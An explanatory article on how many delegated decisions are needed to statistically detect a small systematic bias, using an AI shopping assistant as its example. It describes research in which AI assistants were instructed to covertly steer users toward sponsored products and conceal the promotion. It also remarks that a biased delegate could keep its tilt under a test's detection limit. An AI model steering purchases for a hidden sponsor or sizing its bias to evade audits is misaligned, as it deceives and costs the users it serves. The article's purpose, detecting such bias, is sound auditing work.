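# Detecting small systematic biases in delegated decisions: what one principal can find and what pooled data can find

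## What a tilt is and why a single decision cannot show it

When one person decides on another's behalf, the two may want different things, and the one who handed over the decision usually knows less about it than the one who made it. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone decides: an investor, a firm buying supplies, the user of an AI assistant. The *delegate* is whoever does the deciding, human or machine. (Many sources say "agent", but AI researchers use that word for any software that acts by itself, so "delegate" is safer here.)

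Gross disloyalty, such as a broker emptying a client's account, tends to be discovered. It is harder to detect a delegate that slightly favours somebody else's interest in decision after decision, where results vary a good deal anyway. The principal sees a run of mildly disappointing outcomes and cannot tell whether to blame the delegate or bad luck. Statistical analysis can distinguish the two, given enough decisions and a decent estimate of what a loyal delegate would have achieved, but it can require far more decisions than one principal will ever make.

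### One purchase

Suppose an AI assistant makes 300 purchases a year for one user. Each purchase has a fair price, which is what a loyal assistant would pay for that item on average. Actual costs vary around the fair price because stock runs out, sales end and delivery fees change. This variation is the *noise*. Its standard deviation, written σ, is $20 in this example, so about two purchases in three cost within $20 of the fair price.

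Suppose the assistant favours a particular seller, and its purchases cost the user 50 cents more on average than a loyal assistant's would. That 50 cents is the *tilt*, written δ, which is the average amount per decision by which a biased delegate's outcomes are worse for the principal than a loyal delegate's. Because the tilt is an average, an extra 50 cents on every purchase and an extra $5 on every tenth purchase are the same tilt. Dividing the tilt by the noise gives the *standardised tilt*, d = 0.50/20 = 0.025. Psychologists use the same ratio to describe differences between groups, and the assistant's d is an eighth of the 0.2 that they conventionally call "small" (*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*).

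Two bell curves can represent the costs of a loyal assistant's purchases and a tilted assistant's. They have the same width, but the tilted assistant's curve is 50 cents to the right. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, gives the shared area under two such curves as 2Φ(−|d|/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d = 0.025, so the overlap is 99.0%. The loyal assistant pays more than the fair price on 50% of purchases and the tilted one on 51%. If we compare one purchase from each, the tilted assistant's is more expensive 50.7% of the time.

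A single purchase that costs $40 more than the fair price is weak evidence of a tilt. That result is only 1.05 times as likely from the tilted assistant as from the loyal one, so a user who began by thinking the two equally probable should raise the probability of a tilt from 50% to about 51%. A single purchase would have to cost roughly $2,400 too much to be 20 times as likely under the tilt, and an overpayment that large would raise other questions.

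The calculation assumes that costs follow a bell curve, which is not exactly true of real costs, though correcting this would change the figures more than the conclusion. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the $20 includes everything the user does not know about what each item should have cost. A user who knew the right price to the cent could catch a 50-cent overcharge on the spot. The noise therefore comes partly from the market and partly from the user's ignorance, some of which the user can reduce by learning more about prices.

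Being present for the decision does not seem to help much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people each pick one eBook from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chat assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. That figure rose to 61.2% when the researchers instructed the assistant to push sponsored books, and was 40.7% when they also told it to hide the promotion. Only 22.3% and 14.6% of people in those two groups, respectively, reported noticing any bias. Most people missed this steering even though it was much stronger than a bias of 50 cents in $20. The researchers could detect it because they knew which books were sponsored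 and could average over about 400 choices in each group.

### Many purchases

Averaging works because the total tilt grows faster than the noise. Each purchase adds 50 cents of tilt, so after n purchases the tilt has cost the user 0.50 × n dollars. Luck accumulates more slowly because lucky and unlucky purchases partly cancel. If luck is independent from one purchase to the next, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. One purchase has a variance of 20² = 400, so the total for n purchases has a variance of 400n and a standard deviation of √(400n) = 20 × √n dollars. For two purchases, that is about $28, rather than double the $20 for one.

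| Purchases | Time at 300 a year | Total cost of the tilt | Standard deviation of the total | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about a day | $0.50 | $20 | $20.00 |
| 100 | 4 months | $50 | $200 | $2.00 |
| 300 | 1 year | $150 | $346 | $1.15 |
| 1,600 | 5 years 4 months | $800 | $800 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | 33 years | $5,000 | $2,000 | $0.20 |

After one purchase, luck is 40 times the size of the tilt. After a year, it is still more than twice the size. The two are equal at 1,600 purchases, and beyond that the tilt is larger.

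The last column holds the same information per purchase. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an average. It measures how far the average of n purchases typically falls from its long-run value by chance. It equals σ/√n, which for a year of purchases is 20/√300, or $1.15. Habibzadeh (2025) checks this formula in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, using blood sugar readings from 36 people with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL. The formula gives a standard error of 30/√36 = 5, and the averages of 10,000 simulated samples of 36 people had a standard deviation of 5.01. The simulated averages also formed a bell curve, which is why the exact shape of the cost distribution matters little once a record contains hundreds of purchases.

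More data does not make a single purchase more informative. The two curves for individual costs overlap by 99% whether the user has seen ten purchases or ten million. Only the curves for the averages narrow. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* draws this contrast for any two properties. A user with a long record may be able to show that the assistant is tilted but still be unable to identify any one purchase as the result of the tilt.

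To judge the assistant by its average overpayment, the user needs a statistical test. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the data might contradict. Here the claim is that the assistant is loyal, meaning that it pays no more than the fair price on average. The user chooses a cut-off before looking at the record. With 300 purchases, a loyal assistant has a 5% chance of exceeding a cut-off of $1.90 in average overpayment (about $570 over the year) through bad luck. That 5% is the *false alarm rate*, the probability of judging a loyal delegate disloyal.

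The test is one-sided because a user has no complaint against an assistant that saves money. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, endorse one-sided tests when the practical question is one-sided, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a tilt of a given size. With one year of data, or 300 purchases, the test has an 11% chance of detecting a tilt of 50 cents, which is not much better than its 5% chance of flagging an assistant with no tilt. The same test on the same purchases would detect a tilt of $5 more than 99% of the time, so any statement of power has to include the size of the tilt.

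Suppose 1,000 users run the one-year test, which has a 5% false alarm rate, and 100 of them have a tilted assistant. The test will flag about 45 of the 900 loyal assistants and about 11 of the 100 tilted ones, so about four in five flags are false. A 5% false alarm rate therefore does not mean that a flagged assistant is 95% likely to be tilted, a misreading that Greenland and colleagues list among the standard errors. Passing the test is also weak evidence of loyalty, since about 89 of the 100 tilted assistants pass.

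### Tilt, error and intention

A tilted delegate's errors lean in one direction, so they don't average out over many decisions. A merely erratic delegate's errors mostly do. For example, an assistant that overpays by $10 one day and beats the fair price by $10 the next makes the user's costs noisier, but over a year its errors mostly cancel.

Some careless errors do consistently go in one direction. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models buy from a mock online shop that showed eight products on a page. In one set of trials, the listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. GPT-4o failed to pick the cheaper one more than 25% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63%. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones in the study did better, though GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly cheaper item in about 9% of trials. Overlooking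 the cheapest of several identical items can only lose the user money. On a $50 item, missing a 1% discount one time in four costs about 12 cents per purchase on average. Whether that is a tilt depends on whether the user's idea of a loyal delegate is a perfect shopper or the same fallible assistant with no lean towards any seller.

Whether a preference for a position on the page is a tilt depends on how the shop arranges its products. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products at random and found that all three of their main models favoured the top row. The models differed on columns, with GPT-4.1 favouring the leftmost and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. The prompt had asked only for a good product for a typical person, and telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. If a shop arranges its page at random, this preference helps no seller in particular and only adds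 noise. It becomes a tilt if the shop rents out the top row and the sellers there charge a little more to cover the rent. The preference can also change without anyone deciding that it should, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row in its preview to favouring the top row in its official release.

A tilt can therefore exist without anyone intending it. Some tilts are deliberate, like the one in the sponsored-book experiment, where the researchers wrote the instruction. Others come from incentives. A broker on commission, for example, may sincerely come to believe in the products that pay best. A habit of favouring the top row is, as far as anyone has shown, an accident of training. If each of these tilts cost a user 50 cents a purchase, the cost records would look the same.

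Statistics alone cannot distinguish a deliberate tilt from an accidental one. A *P value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if every assumption behind the test were true, and Greenland and colleagues stress that a very small one does not show which assumption failed. For the shopping assistant, the test assumes that the assistant is loyal, that the user has estimated the fair price correctly, that chance affects each purchase independently, and that the user did not test five different years and report the worst. If the user's estimate of the fair price is 50 cents too low, a loyal assistant will look exactly like a tilted one. Showing that someone arranged the overpayment requires other evidence, such as the assistant's instructions, the seller's contracts or the logs. Salvi and colleagues point out that this is hard for auditors without access to a system's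 objectives and logs. The user loses the money whatever the motive, but the motive affects the remedy. A developer can patch an accidental tilt, whereas someone who wants the tilt may adjust it to evade the user's tests.

Steering a choice is also different from harming the chooser. Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 in exchange for the book they had picked. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between any two groups, so the people whom the assistant had steered seemed to value their choices about as much as everyone else. This is weak evidence that steering did no harm, because the researchers had assigned sponsorship at random, which made the sponsored books no worse than the rest on average, and a yes-or-no answer at a single price is a crude measure of loss. Still, a sponsor's gain in sales does not measure the buyer's loss. For this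 reason, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a stress test of simulated shopping agents, separates what a model selects from what the user gets out of it, and the tilt δ concerns what the user gets.

For the assistant in the example, it comes to 0.50 × 300 = $150 a year for one user, and $150 million a year for a million users. An effect that is tiny in a single decision can be large in total. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes* makes the same point with an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates at a standardised effect of only 0.1. A million users is a plausible number, since Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23% of US consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

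## How many decisions reveal a tilt of a given size

A year of purchases gives the user an 11% chance of detecting a 50-cent tilt. A longer record would improve that chance, and the user can calculate the length needed in advance with a *power analysis*. The calculation requires a false alarm rate, a power, and the size of tilt the user wants to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, which means flagging one loyal assistant in 20 and missing one tilted assistant in five.

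### Deriving the number

The user will flag the assistant if its average overpayment over n purchases exceeds a cut-off. If the assistant is loyal, this average follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard error of σ/√n. Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre, so the cut-off must be at least 1.645 × σ/√n to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

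Requiring 80% power limits how high the cut-off can be. If the assistant has a tilt of δ, the curve has the same width but is centred on δ. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below its centre, the cut-off can be at most δ − 0.842 × σ/√n.

With a short record, no cut-off meets both conditions. The standard error shrinks as the record grows, and the shortest adequate record is the one for which the two limits coincide:

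1.645 × σ/√n = δ − 0.842 × σ/√n

Rearranging gives δ = 2.487 × σ/√n, so the tilt has to be about two and a half standard errors. Solving for n, and writing d for δ/σ, gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² = 6.18 / d²

For other error rates, only the values in the brackets change: n = (z for false alarms + z for power)²/d², where each z is the number of standard errors for the chosen rate. *Operational Dosage* (2024), a paper on experiments with limited-capacity services, derives power for a one-sided 5% test in much the same way.

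The shopping assistant has d = 0.025, so n = 6.18/0.000625, or about 9,900 purchases. At 300 a year, that would take 33 years. The standard error would then be 20 cents and the cut-off 33 cents.

| Tilt per purchase | d | Purchases needed, one-sided test | Time at 300 a year | Purchases needed, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 0.25 | 99 | 4 months | 126 |
| $2.00 | 0.10 | 620 | 2 years | 785 |
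| $1.00 | 0.05 | 2,500 | 8 years | 3,100 |
| $0.50 | 0.025 | 9,900 | 33 years | 12,600 |
| $0.10 | 0.005 | 247,000 | 820 years | 314,000 |

The last column is for a user who also wants to flag an assistant that pays suspiciously little. That test splits its 5% false-alarm rate between the two ends of the bell curve, which raises the cut-off to 1.960 standard errors and the constant to (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85. All these figures assume that luck is independent from one purchase to the next and that the user runs the test once, at the end.

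Detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many purchases, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) points out for experiments in general. The standard error must also be half as large, and it halves only when the record is four times as long.

The number of purchases needed depends much less on the error rates than on the size of the tilt. If each of the 1,000 users from before, 100 of whom have a tilted assistant, makes 9,900 purchases, the test catches 80 of the tilted assistants but also flags about 45 loyal ones, so more than a third of the flags are false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would leave about one false flag. It would also raise the constant from 6.18 to 15.5, so each user would need about 24,700 purchases, 2.5 times as many. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation*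 (2011) gives the general pattern for a coin that might be slightly unfair: the number of flips needed grows with the inverse square of the bias but only with the logarithm of one over the error probability.

### Choosing the tilt to look for

The user does not know the size of the tilt in advance. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018), written for people who compare algorithms, recommends planning for the smallest effect that would matter, since the test will have more power against anything larger. A user who would not change assistants over less than $300 a year can plan for a tilt of $1 and needs 2,500 purchases. A user with no such minimum can keep checking purchases until the answer is clear, like someone flipping a suspect coin. *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin* (2020) shows that not knowing the bias ε adds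 only a term in log log(1/ε) to the numerator, which grows so slowly that the inverse square still dominates.

A user with a fixed record can solve the formula for the smallest tilt that the test would detect with 80% power. This is 2.487 × σ/√n, or $2.87 after one year and 91 cents after ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers who compare AI models use a power analysis to check whether a set of test questions is large enough for their purpose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in Miller's worked example, collecting more answers to each question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. By the formula, tripling the number of questions would have lowered it by about as much.

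A test planned for one size of tilt can give inconsistent results on smaller ones. A test with 80% power against a 50-cent tilt flags a 25-cent tilt 34% of the time, so two users with the same 25-cent tilt would get opposite results 45% of the time. Making the results more consistent takes many more decisions. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) considers tests for a biased coin that, run twice on fresh data, disagree with probability at most ρ. Any such test needs at least on the order of 1/(ρε)² flips, where ε is the bias it has to detect. Making disagreement ten times rarer therefore multiplies this minimum by 100.

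### Counting choices instead of dollars

Some delegated decisions are recorded as choices rather than amounts. Suppose a loyal assistant would use each of two sellers half the time, and a tilted one uses its favourite with probability 50% + ε. The user scores each purchase 1 if it went to the favourite and 0 otherwise. With an even split, every score is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and d = ε/0.5 = 2ε. The formula then gives n = 6.18/(2ε)², or about 1.55/ε².

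| Favourite's share | ε | Choices needed | Time at 300 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 155 | 6 months |
| 55% | 0.05 | 620 | 2 years |
| 52% | 0.02 | 3,900 | 13 years |
| 51% | 0.01 | 15,500 | 52 years |
| 50.1% | 0.001 | 1,550,000 | 5,200 years |

To test for a one-point tilt, the user would flag the assistant if the favourite got more than about 7,850 of the 15,500 purchases, about 100 more than half.

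The same misconduct can be much easier to detect from the assistant's choice of sellers than from what the user paid. Suppose each of two sellers is the better buy half the time, and the assistant moves one purchase in ten to its favourite at an extra cost of $5. The tilt averages 50 cents per purchase, and detecting it from costs takes 9,900 purchases. The favourite's share rises to 60%, and detecting that takes only 155 purchases, but the user has to know that a loyal assistant would have split its purchases evenly. A lopsided share also doesn't establish what the user lost, as the sponsored-book experiment showed.

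### Why a cleverer test does not help

If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, a more sophisticated test can't shorten the thirty-three years by finding a pattern that the average conceals, even though averaging discards almost everything in the record. This follows from a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a record if the assistant is tilted divided by its probability if the assistant is loyal. A test is a list of the records on which the user would flag the assistant. Adding a record to the list raises the false alarm rate by that record's probability under loyalty and raises the power by its probability under the tilt. If the user accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, they get the most power by adding records in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until the rate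 reaches 5%. Any other list with the same false alarm rate replaces some of these records with ones that add less power for the same increase in false alarms.

For bell-shaped costs, an overpayment of x dollars has a likelihood ratio of exp(dx/σ − d²/2). For a $40 overpayment, this is the 1.05 from the previous section. Because purchases are independent, the user multiplies their ratios, which means adding the exponents. For a record of a given length, the result depends only on the sum of the overpayments. Ranking records by likelihood ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by average overpayment, so the user's simple test is the best one. Any test with these error rates needs at least 6.18/d² purchases, and this includes a neural network trained on the same list of overpayments. Information that the list leaves out, such as better estimates of what each item should have cost, could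 lower this minimum because it reduces the noise.

This argument depends on the bell curve. A rougher argument works for other shapes and also explains where the square comes from. It uses the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Flagging the assistant is one such event. Its probability is the power if the assistant is tilted and the false alarm rate if the assistant is loyal, so the power can exceed the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. Equivalently, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least one minus that distance. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this, and also that a likelihood ratio test attains the minimum. For a single purchase, the minimum is 99.0%, the overlap between the two curves. Flagging assistants at random gives a total of 100%,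 so one purchase improves on guessing by one percentage point.

For a long record, the total variation distance can be awkward to compute. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is easier. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the assistant really is tilted, and for independent purchases it simply adds up. One purchase contributes d²/2, so n purchases contribute nd²/2. Pinsker's inequality then states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which here is √n × d/2. Combining the two steps gives

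false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − √n × d/2

With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the left side of the inequality is 0.25, so √n × d/2 must be at least 0.75 and n at least 2.25/d². For the 50-cent tilt, that is at least 3,600 purchases, or 12 years. For a single year's record, the inequality implies that the two error rates of any test add up to at least 78%. The best possible test has a total of 83%.

The proof in *High-Dimensional Statistics* uses a weaker version of Pinsker's inequality, without the factor of one half, which would give a minimum of only 1.125/d². *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* applies the sharper version to coins, but even that gives a minimum well below the 9,900 purchases the user really needs. Other bounds of this type are looser still. For a rule that must tell a fair coin from a biased one with 99% accuracy either way, the bound in *Introduction to Multi-Armed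 Bandits* (2019) is 625 flips for a one-point bias, while the normal formula gives a real requirement of about 54,000. All these bounds grow with the inverse square of the tilt, so they are useful for showing how the requirement scales, but not for estimating its actual size.

The square arises because high and low prices almost cancel as evidence. The larger term in the log likelihood ratio, dx/σ − d²/2, is dx/σ, which counts for the tilt when the user overpays and against it when the user gets a bargain. This term averages zero if the assistant is loyal and d² if it is tilted, because x then averages only δ. The log ratio therefore averages −d²/2 under loyalty and d²/2 under the tilt, so halving the tilt leaves each purchase with a quarter of the evidence. These small amounts add up, and after 9,900 purchases a typical record from a tilted assistant is about 22 times as likely under the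 tilt as under loyalty.

The most general version of the law uses the *squared Hellinger distance*, h². This is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. It is useful because 1 − h² multiplies across independent observations. The product after n observations is (1 − h²)ⁿ, which stays close to 1 until n is comparable to 1/h².

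*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) covers any two distributions that are not too far apart. If both error rates are below 25%, the best test needs 1/h² observations, up to constants and a logarithmic factor that depends on the error rates. For the shopping assistant, h² is about d²/8, so 1/h² is about 12,800. For a one-point tilt in an even choice, h² is about ε²/2, so 1/h² is about 20,000. The exact requirements, 9,900 and 15,500, are of the same order.

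Pensia and colleagues contribute a formula for cases where one kind of error must be far rarer than the other. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives a shorter proof with explicit constants. When the error targets are strict enough, the number of observations proven sufficient is only about four times the number proven necessary.

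### Where the inverse-square law fails

The number of decisions needed is only roughly inverse-square in the tilt, because h² is not always proportional to the square of the tilt. The most useful exception is a tilt that produces events a loyal delegate never produces. Suppose the user has told the assistant never to buy an extended warranty, and a tilted assistant adds one to a fraction ε of purchases. A single warranty reveals the tilt, so the user doesn't need an average or a cut-off, and there are no false alarms. The test misses the tilt only if no warranty appears in n purchases, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this probability falls to 20% after about 160 purchases, or roughly six months, compared with 52 years for a one-point tilt in an even choice.

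Pensia and colleagues analyse this case as a choice between an event of probability 0 and an event of probability ε. Here h² is about ε/2, so the number of observations needed grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². They use the example to show that this number can depend on which error the tester most wants to avoid. The false alarm rate is zero however many purchases the user checks, but cutting the miss rate from 20% to 1% takes about 460 purchases instead of 160.

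Even a loyal assistant makes mistakes. If it buys an unwanted warranty once in 1,000 purchases, and the tilt still adds one percentage point, the user needs about 270 purchases to detect the tilt, compared with 160 if a loyal assistant never buys one. If the loyal rate is one in 100, the user needs roughly 900. A lemma in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) covers the range between these cases and the even choice. Telling apart two events with small probabilities a and b, where a is the smaller, takes at least on the order of a/(b − a)² observations, so for a tilt of a given size, the user may need less data when the event is rarer under loyalty. A clear prohibition can therefore reduce the records a user needs by many years, provided that the delegate can't serve the same outside interest without breaking it.

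The number of decisions needed can grow faster than the inverse square of the tilt's size. In *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models*, Balanov, Bendory and Edidin (2026) study data that depend on a weak signal of strength β and on a variable the observer can't see. They expand the likelihood ratio in powers of β and find the lowest power, r, at which the data identify the unknown quantity. Estimating that quantity takes at least on the order of 1/β^(2r) observations. An ordinary tilt moves the average directly, so r = 1 and the inverse square applies.

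For an example with r = 2, suppose an assistant follows a hidden schedule that costs the user an extra 50 cents on a random half of purchases and saves 50 cents on the rest. This is not a tilt, because the average doesn't change, but the user might still want to know that somebody is interfering. The main change in a list of overpayments is that the variance rises from 400 to 400.25. Detecting that takes about 12.4/d⁴ purchases, which is 32 million. A user who had the schedule could compare the two halves and would again need only 9,900 purchases.

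Heavy-tailed costs, which include occasional extreme values, are a more ordinary problem. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs the user $1,000, no matter how loyal the assistant is. These accidents raise the variance from 400 to about 1,400 and the number of purchases needed to detect a 50-cent tilt from 9,900 to about 35,000. According to *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018), data of this kind can have too much variance for any meaningful conclusion.

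A robust average, which limits the influence of extreme values, can recover much of the loss. The user could count every overpayment above $60 as $60. The user could also divide the record into groups, average each group, and take the median of those averages, a method called the median of means. Balanov and colleagues use a version of it in one of their estimators.

A robust average may discard the tilt along with the accidents. An assistant that overcharges by $500 once in 1,000 purchases has a tilt of 50 cents, and capping at $60 would leave only about 6 cents of it. If loyal assistants never overpay by $500, the user would do better to watch for a single such overpayment, since there is an 80% chance of seeing one within about 1,600 purchases. But if loyal assistants sometimes overpay by that much, neither method works well, and the user needs a way to tell the accidents from the overcharges.

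Every figure so far also assumes that the user knows the fair price exactly. If the user instead estimates it from n comparable purchases by an assistant already known to be loyal, the test compares two averages, each with a variance of σ²/n, and their difference has a variance of 2σ²/n. Each sample then has to be twice as large, or 12.4/d² purchases. For the 50-cent tilt, that means about 19,800 purchases by each assistant and 39,600 altogether. Sample-size formulas for online experiments include this doubling because the experiments compare two groups of customers. The rule of thumb in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) is 16σ²/δ² per group, where 16 is the two-sided constant of 7.85, doubled and rounded up.

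The two samples need not be the same size. If the comparison sample is ten times as large as the user's own record, the user needs about 10,900 purchases, a tenth more than if the price were known perfectly. But with fewer than 9,900 comparison purchases, the test cannot reach 80% power against a 50-cent tilt, however many purchases the user makes, because the error in the estimated price is too large by itself.

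## Finding a benchmark for what a loyal delegate would have done

A test for a tilt compares what the delegate did with what a loyal delegate would have done. Nobody observes the loyal delegate's choice, so the user has to estimate it, and that estimate is the *benchmark*. When the benchmark is a price estimated from comparison purchases, a larger sample makes it more precise, but this doesn't help if the purchases aren't comparable to the user's. If they used a discount that the user can't get, the estimate will be too low by the same amount however large the sample is.

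### How an error in the benchmark limits every test

If the user's estimate of the fair price is too low by b dollars on average, the average measured overpayment approaches δ + b as the record grows. If the estimate is too high by b, the average approaches δ − b. More purchases reduce the noise but not this error. A benchmark too low by b therefore makes a loyal assistant appear to have a tilt of b, and a benchmark too high by b hides any tilt smaller than b.

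Extra data can even make the test worse. The table shows how the usual one-sided test performs when the estimated price is wrong by 10 cents.

| Purchases | Chance of flagging a loyal assistant if the estimate is 10 cents too low | Chance of catching a 5-cent tilt if the estimate is 10 cents too high |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 13% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 47% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

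One user with a year of purchases can ignore a 10-cent error in the benchmark, because random variation is much larger. But the same error determines the result when the data covers a million purchases, which is about what 3,300 users make in a year.

Errors that vary from item to item are much less harmful. If the user guesses $5 too high for a kettle and $5 too low for a lamp, these errors add to the noise, and the $20 in the example already includes them. Only the average error across items counts towards b.

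A user who can put a limit on the error can still run a valid test. Suppose the estimate is within b of the fair price on average, in one direction or the other. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the user has to raise the cut-off by b. But the error might instead be hiding b of the tilt, so the test can count on only δ − 2b, and the number of purchases needed becomes

n = 6.18 × σ² / (δ − 2b)²

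A limit of 10 cents on the error raises the number of purchases needed to detect the 50-cent tilt from 9,900 to about 27,500, and a limit of 20 cents raises it to 247,000. If the error could be 25 cents or more, no record is long enough to guarantee 80% power. A delegate that knew the limit could also keep its tilt within that limit.

The user can create a benchmark by assigning some decisions at random. Otherwise the user has to find one.

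### The delegate's own affairs

When estate agents sell their own homes, they have no client to mislead, so Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, used these sales as a benchmark for the ones agents handle for clients. Their data covered 98,038 sales of single-family homes in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including 3,330 in which an agent owned the home.

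*Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (NBER, 2005) traces the expected bias in agents' advice to how they are paid. A seller's agent typically keeps about 1.5% of the price, after the buyer's agent and the agent's own firm have taken their shares, but bears much of the cost of advertising and showing the home. In the paper's example, a price 3.7% higher on a $300,000 house brings the owner another $10,434 and the agent $167. If waiting another week costs the agent more than $167, the agent gains by persuading the client to accept a lower offer now.

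Agents' own homes sold for about 12% more than other homes on the same block and took 15 days longer to sell. This raw difference is a poor benchmark, because the agents' homes were also larger and newer, with more fireplaces and master bathrooms. Levitt and Syverson therefore added controls in steps to compare each home with increasingly similar ones.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Price difference (standard error) | Extra days on the market (standard error) |
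|---|---|---|
| City, year and size of the house | 4.8% (0.4) | 16.89 (2.42) |
| Also age, style, amenities and the listing agent's sales volume | 4.2% (0.4) | 11.03 (2.40) |
| Also keywords in the written description | 3.8% (0.4) | 10.25 (2.39) |
| Also the city block | 3.7% (0.3) | 9.47 (2.25) |

The final estimate is worth about $7,700 on the median home. It is 12 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The benchmark is more open to doubt, because more than two thirds of the original 12% came from differences between the houses, and the controls may have missed others, especially as agents wrote the descriptions themselves. Levitt and Syverson tried two further corrections. When they extended the downward trend in their estimates to the variation their controls did not explain, the differences fell to 3.4% in price and 5.7 days on the market. When they compared agents'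 own homes with homes the same agents sold for clients, the differences were 2.9% and 6.5 days. These corrections lower the price estimate by up to 0.8 percentage points, more than twice its standard error.

The agents' homes may have been nicer in ways that the data missed. Levitt and Syverson argue that nicer homes would have sold faster, as would homes that agents worked harder to sell because they owned them. Their own regressions weaken this argument, because some features raise both the price and the time on the market. A fourth bedroom, for instance, goes with a 6.1% higher price and about 11 more days on the market.

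Patience is a less plausible explanation. A seller who turned down an extra 3.7% to save 9.5 days would be discounting the future at 140% a year. Even at a high discount rate of 20% a year, the agents' advantage is still worth 3.2% of the price. Levitt and Syverson also see little reason for agents to be more willing to take risks than other sellers, since falling house prices also reduce agents' income.

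Their better evidence is that the difference was larger where clients knew less. It was 4.3% on the blocks with the most varied houses, where a neighbour's sale is a poor guide to value, and 2.3% on the most uniform blocks. It also fell from 4.9% in 1992–95 to 2.9% in 2000–02, as sellers gained access to prices online. Hidden differences in quality could produce the contrast between blocks, because controls work worst where houses vary most, but they don't explain the fall over time as easily.

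Levitt and Syverson wanted to separate misleading advice from lack of effort. Either would count as a tilt if a loyal agent would have worked as hard for the client as for themselves.

The study can't show that any particular agent is biased, because 3.7% is an average over many agents. The standard error implies that the noise in one sale of an agent-owned home is about 17% of the price, so detecting a 3.7% bias in a single agent would take roughly 100 to 200 sales of that agent's own homes. The method also requires a delegate that makes the same kind of decision for itself. A shopping assistant buys nothing for itself, although its developer could compare the prices it pays when buying for the company with those it pays when buying for customers.

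### Competing delegates

In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) compared the broker Robinhood with its rivals. Robinhood charged customers no commission and sent their orders to trading firms that paid Robinhood for the orders. These firms can also give customers *price improvement*, a price slightly better than the best public quote.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), some of the firms warned Robinhood that higher payments to the broker would leave less money for price improvement. At least one told it that large brokers typically left 80% of the value to customers and took 20%, but Robinhood negotiated a split of roughly 20% for customers and 80% for itself.

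The SEC found that "certain" Robinhood orders between October 2016 and June 2019 lost about $34.1 million in price improvement compared with what they would have received at competing brokers. That figure is net of the commission of about $5 an order that those brokers charged. The loss averages less than $4 for each of the 9 million accounts that Robinhood had approved by June 2019, so most customers had little chance of noticing it.

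The SEC's order did not explain how the agency had estimated the competitors' prices or which customer orders it had counted. In its press release, the SEC (2020) presented the $34.1 million as the total loss to customers after allowing for the commissions they had saved. But the word "certain" in the SEC's order could mean that the figure covers only some customer orders. Robinhood's own analysis in March 2019 had concluded that customers would do better elsewhere on most orders of more than 100 shares. On orders of more than 500 shares, they lost over $15 on average, three times the commission they saved. On a small order, the saved commission could easily exceed the loss. If the SEC counted only the orders on which customers lost more than they saved, $34.1 million overstates the net loss across all customers. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the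 findings.

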